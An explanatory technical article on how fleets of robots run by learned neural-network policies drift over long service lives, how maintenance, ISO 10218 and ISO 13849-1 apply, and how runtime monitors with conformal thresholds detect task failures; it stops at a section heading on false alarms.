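# Keeping robot fleets with learned policies safe over long service lives: drift, updates, recalls and retirement

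## Robot fleets, learned policies and long service lives

A robot fleet is a group of similar machines that run the same software and are controlled by one maker or operator. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and, more recently, humanoid robots work in fleets. In a growing number of fleets, a trained neural network determines movements that engineers once programmed by hand. Such a fleet can pass every test before sale and still become dangerous later, because parts wear, streets and buildings change, and the maker keeps replacing the network while the machines are in service.

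Drift is a change in how safely a robot behaves that occurs without any change to its software. A release is a numbered version of the software, including the network, that the maker sends to the fleet. Car makers, medical device makers and factories have decades of experience with ageing machines and faulty software, but mostly with behaviour that engineers specified. It is still unclear how much of that experience applies to learned behaviour, and the answer differs from one practice to the next.

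### How a learned policy moves a robot

A learned policy is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings, and often a spoken or written instruction, into a robot's movements. In symbols:

*a* = π(*o*, *ℓ*; *θ*)

Here *o* stands for the current sensor readings, *ℓ* for the instruction, *a* for the action and *θ* for the network's weights, the numbers (up to billions of them) that training has set.

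*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes the cycle around this function. Cameras, touch sensors and joint encoders (which measure the angle of each joint) take readings of the robot's body and surroundings. The model selects an action, a controller converts it into motor commands, and the motors move the body. The next readings reflect the effects of that movement, and the cycle repeats. Parts of the cycle can run at different speeds. For example, the robot can plan its task slowly but correct its movements quickly when the gripper touches something.

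A vision-language-action model is a large learned policy that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs motor actions. Developers usually start with a network trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. Some of these models are already in commercial use. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the Japanese company Telexistence runs its convenience-store robots on them and has fine-tuned them (trained them further) for several tasks at the cashier's counter. In June 2026, Amazon showed an upgraded mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational prompts, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

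Gao and colleagues separate execution, in which fresh observations change the robot's next action while the weights stay fixed, from training, in which recorded experience produces candidate weights. Those candidates need validation before release, and a release does not by itself put the new policy into operation on any particular robot. In the formula above, a release changes *θ*, while drift leaves *θ* alone and changes *o* or what the body does when it receives *a*. For example, if a camera slips by one degree in its mount, the same network receives a different picture and the robot may reach for the wrong place.

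The two can look alike from outside. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been stale, the chosen grasp unsuitable, or the movement late. With a hand-programmed arm, an engineer can at least find the line of code that set the grip, but a learned policy has no such line, so engineers have to diagnose the failure from recorded readings and repeated trials.

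Engineers therefore do not leave safety to the policy alone. Beside it they install safety functions: separate, usually simple and rule-based mechanisms, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, that keep the machine safe whatever the policy does. On a mobile robot one of these is often a laser scanner wired to the brakes. If anything enters a fixed zone around the machine, the brakes engage, and the network has no part in it. The size of the zone follows from the speed *v*, the reaction time *t* and the braking deceleration *b*:

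*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*b*

A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 1.05 metres to stop, of which it covers 0.3 metres while reacting and 0.75 metres while braking. This calculation doesn't use the policy's weights, so it stays valid through every release, provided that a separate limiter holds the speed to 1.5 metres per second.

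This protection covers only some hazards. A scanner that monitors the floor does not protect anyone from a heavy box that the arm has left on the edge of a shelf. Contact is another gap. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, calls the typical commercial robot "numb and dumb": on unexpected contact, industrial robots have tended to "either emergency stop or smash through" it, often with no sensor to register the hit. Stopping can also be dangerous, because a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. The safety of these machines therefore depends partly on the policy, and that part can change with each release.

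### How large the fleets are

Waymo, the largest driverless-taxi operator in the United States, had 4,488 vehicles across two hardware generations in late November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Warehouse fleets are far larger. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, across a network of more than 300 facilities.

That million is not a count of learned policies in the sense used here. The large AI model that Amazon introduced alongside the milestone predicts how traffic among mobile robots will develop, and does not move an arm. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes it as a family of models called DeepFleet, trained on millions of hours of data from the company's own buildings. Amazon expects it to improve travel efficiency by 10 percent. An error in such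 a model could cause congestion across a building.

Humanoids are the fastest-growing group, and the least certain to count. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put third-quarter shipments in 2026 at more than 16,000 and the total for the first nine months at more than 38,000, as reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). For the first half of the year alone there are three different totals:

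| Count for January to June 2026 | Humanoids shipped worldwide | Chinese share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 | |
| IDC, another research firm | about 24,400 (implied by its Chinese figures) | 77.9% |
| Count reported in August | about 19,100 | more than 97% |

The first row comes directly from Counterpoint Research (2026), the second from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and the third from TechNode (2026). The totals are within about 30 percent of one another, but the two Chinese shares imply non-Chinese shipments of roughly 5,400 robots in one case and fewer than 600 in the other. The firms presumably use different criteria for which robots to count. Calculating an accident rate requires better data than shipment counts, which also do not show how many robots are in operation.

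Most of these humanoids do not work in factories. In Counterpoint's first-half figures, manufacturing took 13 percent of shipments and warehousing and logistics took 5 percent. According to Infox.ru, growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, amusement parks and public transport, while industrial use still consisted mostly of experimental projects. This matters for safety because visitors to an amusement park have not been trained in how to stand near a robot. Humanoids are still few compared with conventional industrial robots. *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (Kitson, 2026) gives figures from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, showing that about 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, compared with some 542,000 conventional industrial robots installed in 2024.

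### Long lives and short release cycles

The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, and many run much longer. The International Federation of Robotics has long assumed a service life of about twelve years when it estimates how many industrial robots are in use. Hospitals commonly keep infusion pumps and scanners for about ten years.

Nobody can give such a figure for humanoids yet, since nearly all of them are less than two years old. Some robots with learned policies may never get near it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Amazon's Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. On 25 February 2026, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in operations. Four months is an extreme case, but it shows that a robot can leave service for reasons unrelated to wear. Planning for a service life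 of ten years or more is reasonable for expensive machinery, but nobody has yet observed one that long in robots with learned policies.

Robots get new software much more often than they are replaced. A car maker that delivers updates over the network may send a release every few weeks, and Counterpoint describes the leading humanoid makers as building the means for "rapid model iteration". At one release every eight weeks, a machine that lasts twelve years goes through 78 releases, and the version that passed the tests before sale runs for just over 1 percent of the machine's life.

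Three older industries offer precedents. Carmakers send new software to vehicles that other people own. In the United States, they must also by law report safety defects to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and repair them without charge.

Medical device recalls are a useful precedent for robot fleets. The manufacturer of a dangerous pump or defibrillator corrects it or takes it back, usually voluntarily and under Food and Drug Administration supervision. Hospitals then have to find the affected units in their wards and storerooms.

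Industrial robots set the precedent for maintaining robot fleets. The factory that runs a robot arm is responsible for its maintenance, and the factory's technicians or contractors change grease, belts, brakes and gearboxes on the manufacturer's schedule. The arm's program often stays the same for years, so if the arm begins to miss its target, the cause is probably a fault in the hardware or the surroundings. This is harder to infer in a fleet that receives a new policy every eight weeks, because the policy could also be the cause.

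### An invented fleet of 5,000 robots

The worked examples from here on use an invented fleet of 5,000 mobile robots with arms, which their maker plans to keep in service for 12 years. Each works 2,000 hours a year, about as much as a full-time employee. The robots come in three hardware revisions, A, B and C, and all receive a new release every eight weeks. The safety target is at most one serious injury per 10 million hours of work.

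| Revision | Robots | Hours per year | Hours per release | Hours in 12 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 2 million | 0.31 million | 24 million |
| B | 2,500 | 5 million | 0.77 million | 60 million |
| C | 1,500 | 3 million | 0.46 million | 36 million |
| Whole fleet | 5,000 | 10 million | 1.54 million | 120 million |

The target therefore allows an average of one serious injury a year, or twelve over the life of the fleet. Each robot works 24,000 hours in its life and, at the target rate, has about a 1 in 400 chance of seriously injuring someone in that time. Even if one robot completes its service life without a serious injury, that is almost no evidence that the fleet meets the target.

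A fleet of 5,000 robots that share one policy carries a different risk from 5,000 separate machines, because any fault in the policy is in every robot. Suppose first that each robot had its own independently developed software, with a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault that makes serious injuries 100 times as frequent as the target allows. About 50 robots would have the fault, each causing 0.02 injuries a year, so together they would add about one injury a year to the fleet's total. If all 5,000 robots instead run the same policy, with the same 1 percent chance of the same fault, then most probably no robot has it. If the policy does have it, the fleet causes 100 injuries a year.

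The expected harm is the same in both cases, since 1 percent of 100 is one, but sharing concentrates it in rare, large events instead of small, steady amounts. If each of the 78 releases over twelve years independently has a 1 percent chance of the fault, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.99⁷⁸, or 54 percent. A faulty release left in place for its full eight weeks would cause about 15 serious injuries, more than the target allows in the fleet's entire life.

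A shared fault is also harder to notice by comparing robots. Fifty faulty robots among 5,000 stand out because the rest work properly, but a fault in the shared policy affects them all. But evidence of a shared fault accumulates quickly. At 100 injuries a year, the first would come, on average, within four days, and a maker that was watching could stop the release long before the eight weeks were up. One good release can then repair every machine faster than any workshop campaign could. Whether a shared policy makes a fleet safer or more dangerous than separate machines depends largely on how fast the maker detects a fault and how reliably it can correct it.

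Rivers reports two recalls of Waymo's fleet on one day in November 2026, each of which appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles. One followed eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. That recall concerned software and covered both hardware generations, whereas a bad batch of brake hoses would have led to a recall of only the cars that had those hoses.

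Robots that share weights can still differ physically. Gao and colleagues point out that one arm may be unable to perform a movement that another can. The maker of the invented fleet therefore has to test each release separately on revisions A, B and C. Each test result applies to a validated configuration, the exact combination of policy, software, hardware revision and calibration tested together. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph that shares its main title with the survey, treats the deployment of compatible configurations across a fleet as a separate subject. In the invented fleet, 78 releases on three revisions make 234 configurations over twelve years. That count is right only if all 2,500 revision B robots stay identical, but after a few thousand hours of work they no longer are.

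## How robots change in service, and what maintenance corrects

Two revision B robots can leave the factory on the same day, run the same releases for three years and end up behaving differently. One has carried heavier boxes, the other has a replacement camera, and the layout of both their buildings has changed. Such drift comes from the robot's body, its surroundings, the people near it and the systems that support it. Much of factory maintenance practice still works when a learned policy controls the arm. The reliability figures used with it are harder to transfer, because they describe hardware that fails at random.

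### Where drift comes from

The body wears in ways that a technician can usually measure. Gear teeth wear down and leave play, so the gripper can wobble while the motor stands still. An encoder that has lost its zero position reports every angle with the same error. Rubber gripper pads go smooth, dust clouds a lens, and a knock turns a camera in its mount. These faults differ greatly in their effect at the object. A small rotation by an angle *θ* displaces a point at distance *r* by

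*e* = *r* tan *θ*

A camera that has turned by one degree misplaces an object 0.8 metres away by about 14 millimetres (0.8 metres × 0.0175 radians). At the same distance, an encoder offset of 0.1 degrees in the shoulder joint moves the gripper by 1.4 millimetres, and one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) of gear play moves it by 0.2 millimetres. If the open gripper has 10 millimetres to spare on each side of a box, it still clears the box with either joint fault but hits it with the camera fault.

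When a camera moves in a conventional vision system, a technician can measure its new position and enter it in the software, but a learned policy often has no setting for this. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* that a policy trained with one camera position and one base position encodes both in its weights.

A robot's surroundings change even when nobody touches the robot. A supplier may replace brown cardboard with glossy black film, or low winter sun may reach the packing tables for a few weeks each year. Objects also turn up in new places. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested 14 policies in simulation, altering the scene while the robot was working. Moving the target object caused the largest loss in performance for 11 of them.

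People grow used to robots. In the first month, a warehouse worker may wait until the arm has stopped before taking a box from it. A year later, the same worker may pull the box out while the arm is still moving, and the cameras show a hand where the training recordings had none. The stopping distance of 1.05 metres calculated earlier is enough only if the person stands still. ISO 13855, the standard for where to place scanners and light curtains, uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 1.2 seconds to react and stop, and in that time someone walking towards it covers 1.92 metres. Adding the two distances, the scanner has to detect that person almost 3 metres away. If the maker assumed that workers would stand still, the zone becomes too small when they start walking towards the moving robot.

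Drift can also come from maps, network links and remote staff. An outdated map may send a warehouse robot down an aisle that new racking has blocked. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars had not worn out, their software had not changed since the day before, and they could cross the dark junctions, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo, so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

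### Tests with simulated faults

Most of the evidence on how such shifts affect vision-language-action models comes from simulation, where researchers can change one thing and repeat a task hundreds of times. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single robot arm, on which good models succeed in well over 90 percent of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, lighting, background, the wording of the instruction, image noise and the layout of objects. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most. The final benchmark has 10,030 tasks.

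Newer models have recovered some of the loss. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for the model ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports results for a model that also learns to predict how a scene will develop. The table gives success rates in percent. Its first two rows are from Fei and colleagues.

| Model | Normal conditions | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Different lighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
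| π0 (2025) | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | |

The ΔWAM model has almost overcome the starting-pose problem but still fails in two out of five attempts when the camera has been moved. Training on shifted scenes can help. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings of such scenes, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but its success rate from different starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. A second camera on the wrist also helps a great deal. Without one, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 10.4 percent of attempts when the main camera was moved, so a robot with a clouded wrist lens may no longer be protected if its main camera is knocked out of position.

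Some of these tests move the camera much farther than a loose bracket would, by up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes closer to wear. It keeps the tasks the same and varies eleven properties of the hardware and its set-up, including the camera's angle, the calibration between camera and arm, the position of the base and the size of the gripper pads, each at five levels of severity. Nine models made 500 attempts per condition, 881,500 in all. Across the eight models that completed every suite of tasks, average success fell from 93.2 percent without a fault to 91.4 percent at the mildest level, 76.7 percent at the middle level and 50.9 percent at the harshest.

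Individual models differed widely from this average. On one group of tasks, twisting the camera by two degrees lowered the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 98.8 to 98.0 percent, that of X-VLA from 97.8 to 74.6 percent, and that of NORA from 91.8 to 53.2 percent. The next table lists the largest fault each model tolerated in the tests before its success rate first dropped below 80 percent.

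| Model | Camera twist | Camera-to-arm calibration error | Base displacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 15° | 10° | 5 cm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5° | 5° | 2 cm |
| X-VLA | 2° | at least 25° | 10 cm |
| NORA | less than 2° | 2° | 1 cm |

X-VLA outputs a target position for the hand, whereas most of the other policies output small displacements from the hand's current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that an absolute target lets the arm keep correcting a calibration error, while errors in displacements can accumulate. X-VLA nevertheless performs badly when the camera is rotated. If the maker of the invented fleet replaced a policy like π0.5 with one like X-VLA, a camera that had been rotated five degrees out of position for months without much effect would suddenly cause failures. The amount of wear that is acceptable therefore depends on the policy release as well as on the machine.

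Cui and colleagues also separated two effects of a faulty joint reading. When they added noise only to the arm position reported to the policy, average success hardly changed (93.1 against 93.2 percent), probably because most of the models rely on their cameras to locate the arm. When they added the same kind of noise to the motor controller's own reading, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one suite fell from 96 to 47 percent at an error of two centimetres. A real encoder fault affects both readings. Training on altered pictures did not help with faults that don't show in the camera image. With a twisted camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 86.7 percent with this training and 70.1 percent without it, but with a wrong camera-to-arm calibration it scored 66.3 percent with the training and 67.3 percent without it.

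Gripper pad wear did little harm in simulation. Human demonstrations replayed with pads up to 25 percent smaller succeeded 89 to 100 percent as often as usual. But the simulation only shrank the pads, and real rubber also hardens and loses its grip.

Cui and colleagues do not claim that their levels match drift on real robots. A maker would need its own service records to learn how often a camera slips by two degrees. Simulators can also understate how much drift hurts performance. Li and colleagues found that displacing the base lowered a policy's score by 22.0 percentage points when the robot measured positions from its own base, as real robots do. The same displacement lowered the score by only 10.5 points in LIBERO's usual coordinates, which are fixed to the room.

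### Tests on real robots

Li and colleagues trained the policy π0.5 on four tasks with a real UR5e arm, a common industrial model, using 50 demonstrations per task. They then moved the camera's tripod, moved the table and tripod together by 10 centimetres (for the policy, the same as moving the robot's base), or did both. Over 20 attempts per task and condition, the success rate was 92.5 percent in the original set-up, 60 percent with the camera moved, 40 percent with the base moved and 30 percent with both moved. In the task of putting toast into a toaster, the robot reached for the slot's old position in almost every attempt with the base moved.

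Their remedy estimates both displacements from one picture with depth information. The robot's joint angles determine where its arm should appear in the picture, and the unmoving background shows whether the camera or the base has moved. The software then converts the picture and the robot's coordinates back to the original set-up. Together with training suited to this conversion, the remedy raised average success under the three shifts from 43.3 to 80 percent. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, changed only the training, teaching a policy to choose the same action from different views of the same scene. Success from an unfamiliar camera position on a real robot rose from 53.3 to 74.4 percent. Both methods reduce the loss in performance, but a robot with a correctly placed camera still did better.

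Robots of the same model can move differently when given the same commands. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *SPACE*, recorded one movement on a Franka arm and replayed its commands 50 times on that arm and on a second one. The average position error was 6.3 millimetres on the first arm and 32.6 millimetres on the second. A policy trained on the first arm to lift a box onto a desk succeeded in 98 percent of 50 attempts on that arm and in 18 percent on the second. The researchers attribute such differences to wear, manufacturing variation and details such as cable tension.

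They improved the result by training a policy to predict the hand's displacement, Δ*p*, instead of the command that produces it. A small linear model then calculates the command *u* for the particular robot:

*u* = *W*Δ*p* + *b*

A calibration run of less than a minute supplies *W* and *b*, and the software adjusts them while the robot works. With this method the second arm succeeded in 84 percent of attempts. The experiment involved only two arms, so it doesn't show how much a fleet of 5,000 would vary, but it is a reason not to rely on a single well-kept robot per revision when testing a release. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, tested its policies on two further robots that had supplied no training data, because individual machines differ.

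Reports of how a single machine changes over months are harder to find. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a commercial humanoid that dances a 9.7-minute routine. In October 2026 it drifted backwards by about 1.5 metres over the routine, which could take it off the edge of a stage. With the same policy, it had drifted less three months earlier, and the researchers were investigating its calibration with the manufacturer.

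All these experiments measure task completion, not injuries. A robot may hit someone while completing its task, or miss a piece of toast without harming anyone. The results show that small physical changes can make a policy move the robot incorrectly, which is a reason to expect that safety will change too, but we cannot calculate an injury rate from them.

### Nine years of drift in a medical model

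Robot experiments usually last minutes or days. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of robot models that run on local computers, notes that such short tests often miss gradual degradation. Longer studies exist in medicine. For *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues used admissions to American veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict whether a patient will develop sudden kidney damage. They then tested the unchanged models on admissions from the following nine years.

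The models remained good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but their risk estimates became too high, largely because kidney injury had become less common. Monitoring only the ranking would not have revealed this error. The overestimate grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

The same can happen to a robot's failure alarm, which compares a risk score with a threshold. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) notes that thresholds set under earlier conditions can become unreliable after those conditions change, even though the policy and the alarm software remain the same.

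### How factories maintain robot arms

Manuals schedule service by running hours, calendar time or whichever comes first. The Japanese manufacturer FANUC specifies new gearbox grease every three years or 11,520 hours for many of its arms. A robot in the invented fleet works 6,000 hours in three years, so it would get new grease at the three-year mark. During the service, a technician also inspects belts, cables and seals and replaces the batteries that preserve the encoders' zero positions while the power is off. Iron particles in the old grease can reveal gear wear before the gripper starts to wobble.

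Brakes need more frequent attention because they hold the arm up when the motors lose power. In a typical brake test, the controller closes the brake on one joint, drives the motor against it with a set torque and reads the encoder. If the joint slips, the controller stops normal operation. Controllers from KUKA, a German robot maker, can request such a test every 46 hours.

A stop test covers the whole stopping process, from sensor to standstill. The technician triggers the emergency stop or the scanner at a known speed and load, then measures the time and distance the robot takes to stop. If worn brakes slow one of the invented robots at 1.2 metres per second squared instead of 1.5, its stopping distance grows from 1.05 to 1.24 metres. A scanner zone based on the old figure is then 19 centimetres too short, even though the safety function's software has not changed.

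Recalibration makes a robot's measurements match its actual positions again. To reset an encoder, the technician moves the joint to a mechanical reference mark and stores that angle as zero. To calibrate a camera, Li and colleagues attached a board with a printed pattern to the gripper, moved the arm to 20 poses and calculated the camera position that best matched the pictures. Repeated calibrations agreed to about 1.8 millimetres and 0.3 degrees, which is equivalent to 4 millimetres at a distance of 0.8 metres. With this method, it is therefore practical to send a technician when the calibration has shifted by more than one degree, but a limit of 0.2 degrees would often send technicians to robots with nothing wrong.

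Before replacing a part, the technician cuts the power and secures the arm against falling. After fitting a new motor or encoder, the technician recalibrates that joint, and after fitting a new gripper, enters its length and weight. The arm then moves at reduced speed (at most 250 millimetres per second) while the technician checks its joint limits and every safety function that the work could have affected. Finally, the robot runs a reference program, and the technician compares its positions with the recorded ones. For a learned policy, this last check is not enough if the new part differs from the old one, such as a camera from another supplier, because nobody has yet tested the current release with that part.

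### What ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1 cover

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for companies that build robots into working installations. The 2025 edition, which replaced the 2011 edition, gives more detailed requirements for safety functions and adds requirements for cybersecurity. It also includes rules on contact between people and robots that were previously in a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. Manufacturers and installers must supply instructions for inspection and maintenance, including tests of the safety functions.

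The standard does not apply to consumer products or to service robots used among the public, so it does not cover many of the humanoids in shops and amusement parks. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards are not being adapted as fast as the technology is changing.

Engineers use ISO 13849-1 to rate safety functions from performance level a (the lowest) to e. The rating depends partly on the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), which is an average rate despite its name. A failure is dangerous if it can prevent the safety function from acting, for example when a relay's contacts weld together and can no longer cut power to the motors.

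| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Per year in the invented fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 10 to 30 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 to 10 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.1 to 1 |

Industrial robot manufacturers commonly have to reach level d for important safety functions. At that level, each such function could fail dangerously on as many as ten robots a year in the invented fleet, which runs 10 million hours a year. A failure can injure someone only if a person is in danger before a test or the controller finds the fault, so ten failures need not cause ten injuries.

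Mission time, in ISO 13849-1, is the period that covers the intended use of the safety-related parts of a control system. The standard's simplified method of calculation assumes 20 years, with a constant failure rate throughout. It does not promise that every component will last so long. For parts that wear with use, manufacturers state a value called B10D, the number of operations by which 10 percent of the parts have failed dangerously. Division by the number of operations per year, *n*, gives the age at which to replace the part:

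T10D = B10D / *n*

A contactor, a heavy-duty relay, with a B10D of 1.3 million operations reaches that number after 6.5 years if it switches 100 times an hour for 2,000 hours a year. It therefore needs replacement once during the fleet's planned 12 years. The 20-year mission time affects retirement only if owners keep the robots much longer than planned.

### What carries over to a learned policy

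The calculations above are based on random hardware failures. Identical relays under the same load fail at different times, and an average over many of them predicts how often one will fail. ISO 13849-1 treats systematic failures separately. These have a definite cause in the design, manufacture or instructions, and they recur until someone removes that cause. The standard addresses them with rules for design, review and testing, not with a rate per hour.

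A policy's errors are systematic. Its weights are the same after 24,000 hours as on the first day, so installing a fresh copy changes nothing. Running two copies does not help much either, because copies that receive the same camera pictures tend to make the same mistake at the same moment. By contrast, two independent relays that each fail to open one time in a thousand will both fail together only one time in a million.

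A policy also has no wear curve from which an engineer could read the right age for replacement. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 1,040 simulated runs of household tasks and found that a stronger disturbance did not always lead to worse performance. Cui and colleagues found a more regular pattern, with success tending to fall as the fault grew in 287 of 292 series of tests. However, it fell at every step in only 193 of 304 series, and the steepness differed from model to model. Wear in the robot's body usually makes a policy perform worse, but nobody can predict from one release how much wear will affect the next.

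A maker can count a policy's errors per hour, whatever their cause, and a fleet needs such counts. But the resulting rate holds only for one release of the policy in one mix of places, people and tasks, whereas a relay's failure rate still applies after the robot moves to another building or receives new software.

Scheduled checks also work well for robots with learned policies, because they limit how long a fault can last. Suppose that 5 percent of the 5,000 robots suffer a displaced camera each year, at random times. Each of these 250 robots then works, on average, for half the interval between checks before the fault is found. Checks every 500 hours leave 62,500 hours of work a year with a displaced camera, and checks every 40 hours leave 5,000. Software can make frequent checks quick; the estimate by Li and colleagues takes about 0.8 seconds at the start of a task. But in 240 simulated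 trials, 41 estimates were badly wrong and the method's own safeguard stopped only 23 of them, so the calibration board is still necessary.

Fixed acceptance tasks are the counterpart of the reference program. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of repeated retraining on humanoids, notes that hardware wear and small differences in object placement can change a task's difficulty considerably. The study therefore used identical arrangements for every model and ran 100 attempts per task in each round. A service technician has less time and might run only 20. Suppose that a healthy robot succeeds in 92.5 percent of attempts and one with a displaced camera in 60 percent, as in the experiment with the UR5e arm. If robots that fail at least 5 of the 20 attempts are sent for repair, the test catches about 95 percent of the displaced cameras and wrongly flags 1.4 percent of healthy robots, or about 70 in the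 whole fleet. It catches only 17 percent of robots whose success rate has slipped to 85 percent. For small faults, measuring the camera's angle directly works better than counting failed attempts.

Recalibration limits stay useful across updates if the maker sets them again for each release. Before each release, engineers can turn the camera by one, two and five degrees, repeat the acceptance tasks at each angle and record where performance starts to fall. If the old policy worked with a camera up to five degrees off and the new one works only up to two, technicians have to recalibrate any robot whose camera is more than two degrees off before installing the new release.

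Retraining a policy is a poor substitute for repairing the robot. Suppose the camera mounts of revision B sag by one degree within a year, and the maker retrains the policy on recordings from those robots. The new policy learns to reach 14 millimetres to one side and their success rate recovers, but the mounts are still loose, and any robot with a properly fitted camera now misses. The Physical Intelligence Team's monograph devotes a section to learning from operation without concealing hardware drift. Here that means repairing the mount first and keeping recordings from faulty robots out of the training data, or at least labelling them.

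Workshop maintenance cannot correct changes in a robot's surroundings, such as a supplier's new packaging or a worker who no longer waits for the arm. These changes can happen the day after a robot passes its inspection, and the maker has to learn of them before it can revise the map, retrain the staff or narrow the operating conditions.

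## Detecting on board that a policy is failing

Between inspections, the robot itself can give the quickest warning of such a change. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a policy while it acts and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Several recent monitors add only milliseconds to each decision and catch a useful share of failed tasks, but they also interrupt tasks that were going well. The usual statistical guarantee on how often these false alarms occur holds only while the robot, its surroundings and its policy stay as they were when the maker calibrated the monitor.

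### From sensor readings to an alarm

Take a robot in the invented fleet that has to move a box from a shelf to a cart. Its policy, like many current ones, outputs an action chunk, a short plan of the next movements. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, takes new pictures and plans again. The version of π0 tested by Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, plans 50 steps ahead and executes five of them. Each time the policy plans, the monitor works through these steps:

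1. It reads its inputs. These can be camera pictures, joint angles, the policy's internal features (numbers that the network computes on the way from picture to movement), or the new plan and what is left of the old one.
2. It converts the inputs into a single score, which should be higher when the task is going wrong.
3. It compares the score with a threshold that the maker has set from recorded runs.
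4. If the score exceeds the threshold, it raises an alarm.
5. The robot responds by slowing down, stopping, trying something else or calling a person.

A failure detector can use the policy's internal features with little extra computation, because the policy already produces them. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on whole runs, each labelled as a success or a failure, to turn these features into a failure score. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond. When the researchers plotted the features of a policy called π0-FAST, failing runs of different tasks ended up in the same region. One run entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

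Disagreement between plans needs no examples of failure. Successive plans overlap in time, so a monitor can check whether the new plan matches the old one for the moments that both cover. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, adds up the differences over a run:

*η* = Σ *D*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ₊₁)

Here *p*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ₊₁ are batches of plans that the policy generates at two successive moments, cut to the time steps they share, and *D* measures how far apart they are. Agia compares batches rather than single plans because a policy may have two good ways around an obstacle and choose between them at random. A robot that keeps switching between left and right builds up a high score.

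### The conformal rule for the threshold

Most of these monitors get their threshold from conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits false alarms without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In its simplest form, the maker records *n* successful runs and notes the highest score in each. For a false alarm rate *a*, the threshold is the score with rank

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉

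counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a rate of 5 percent, *k* is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.

The next successful run brings the total to 100. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that any order of their scores is equally likely, the new run's score has the same chance of taking each rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5 percent.

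The rule also requires a minimum number of runs. With five runs and a target false alarm rate of 10 percent, 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 rounds up to 6, so the rule calls for the sixth score, but there are only five. A 5 percent rate takes at least 19 runs, and a 0.1 percent rate at least 999. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) had five calibration runs per stream of real-robot recordings, aimed for a 50 percent rate on those recordings, and reported no false alarm figures for real robots.

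Many monitors use a threshold that changes during the run, because scores rise and fall even when nothing is wrong. They take the average score of successful runs at each moment and add a margin, chosen so that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − *a*. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this bound applies to a whole run and assumes exchangeability. The bound does not cover missed failures. Agia points out that a guarantee on those would require failed runs in the calibration data as well.

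### False alarms across 5,000 robots

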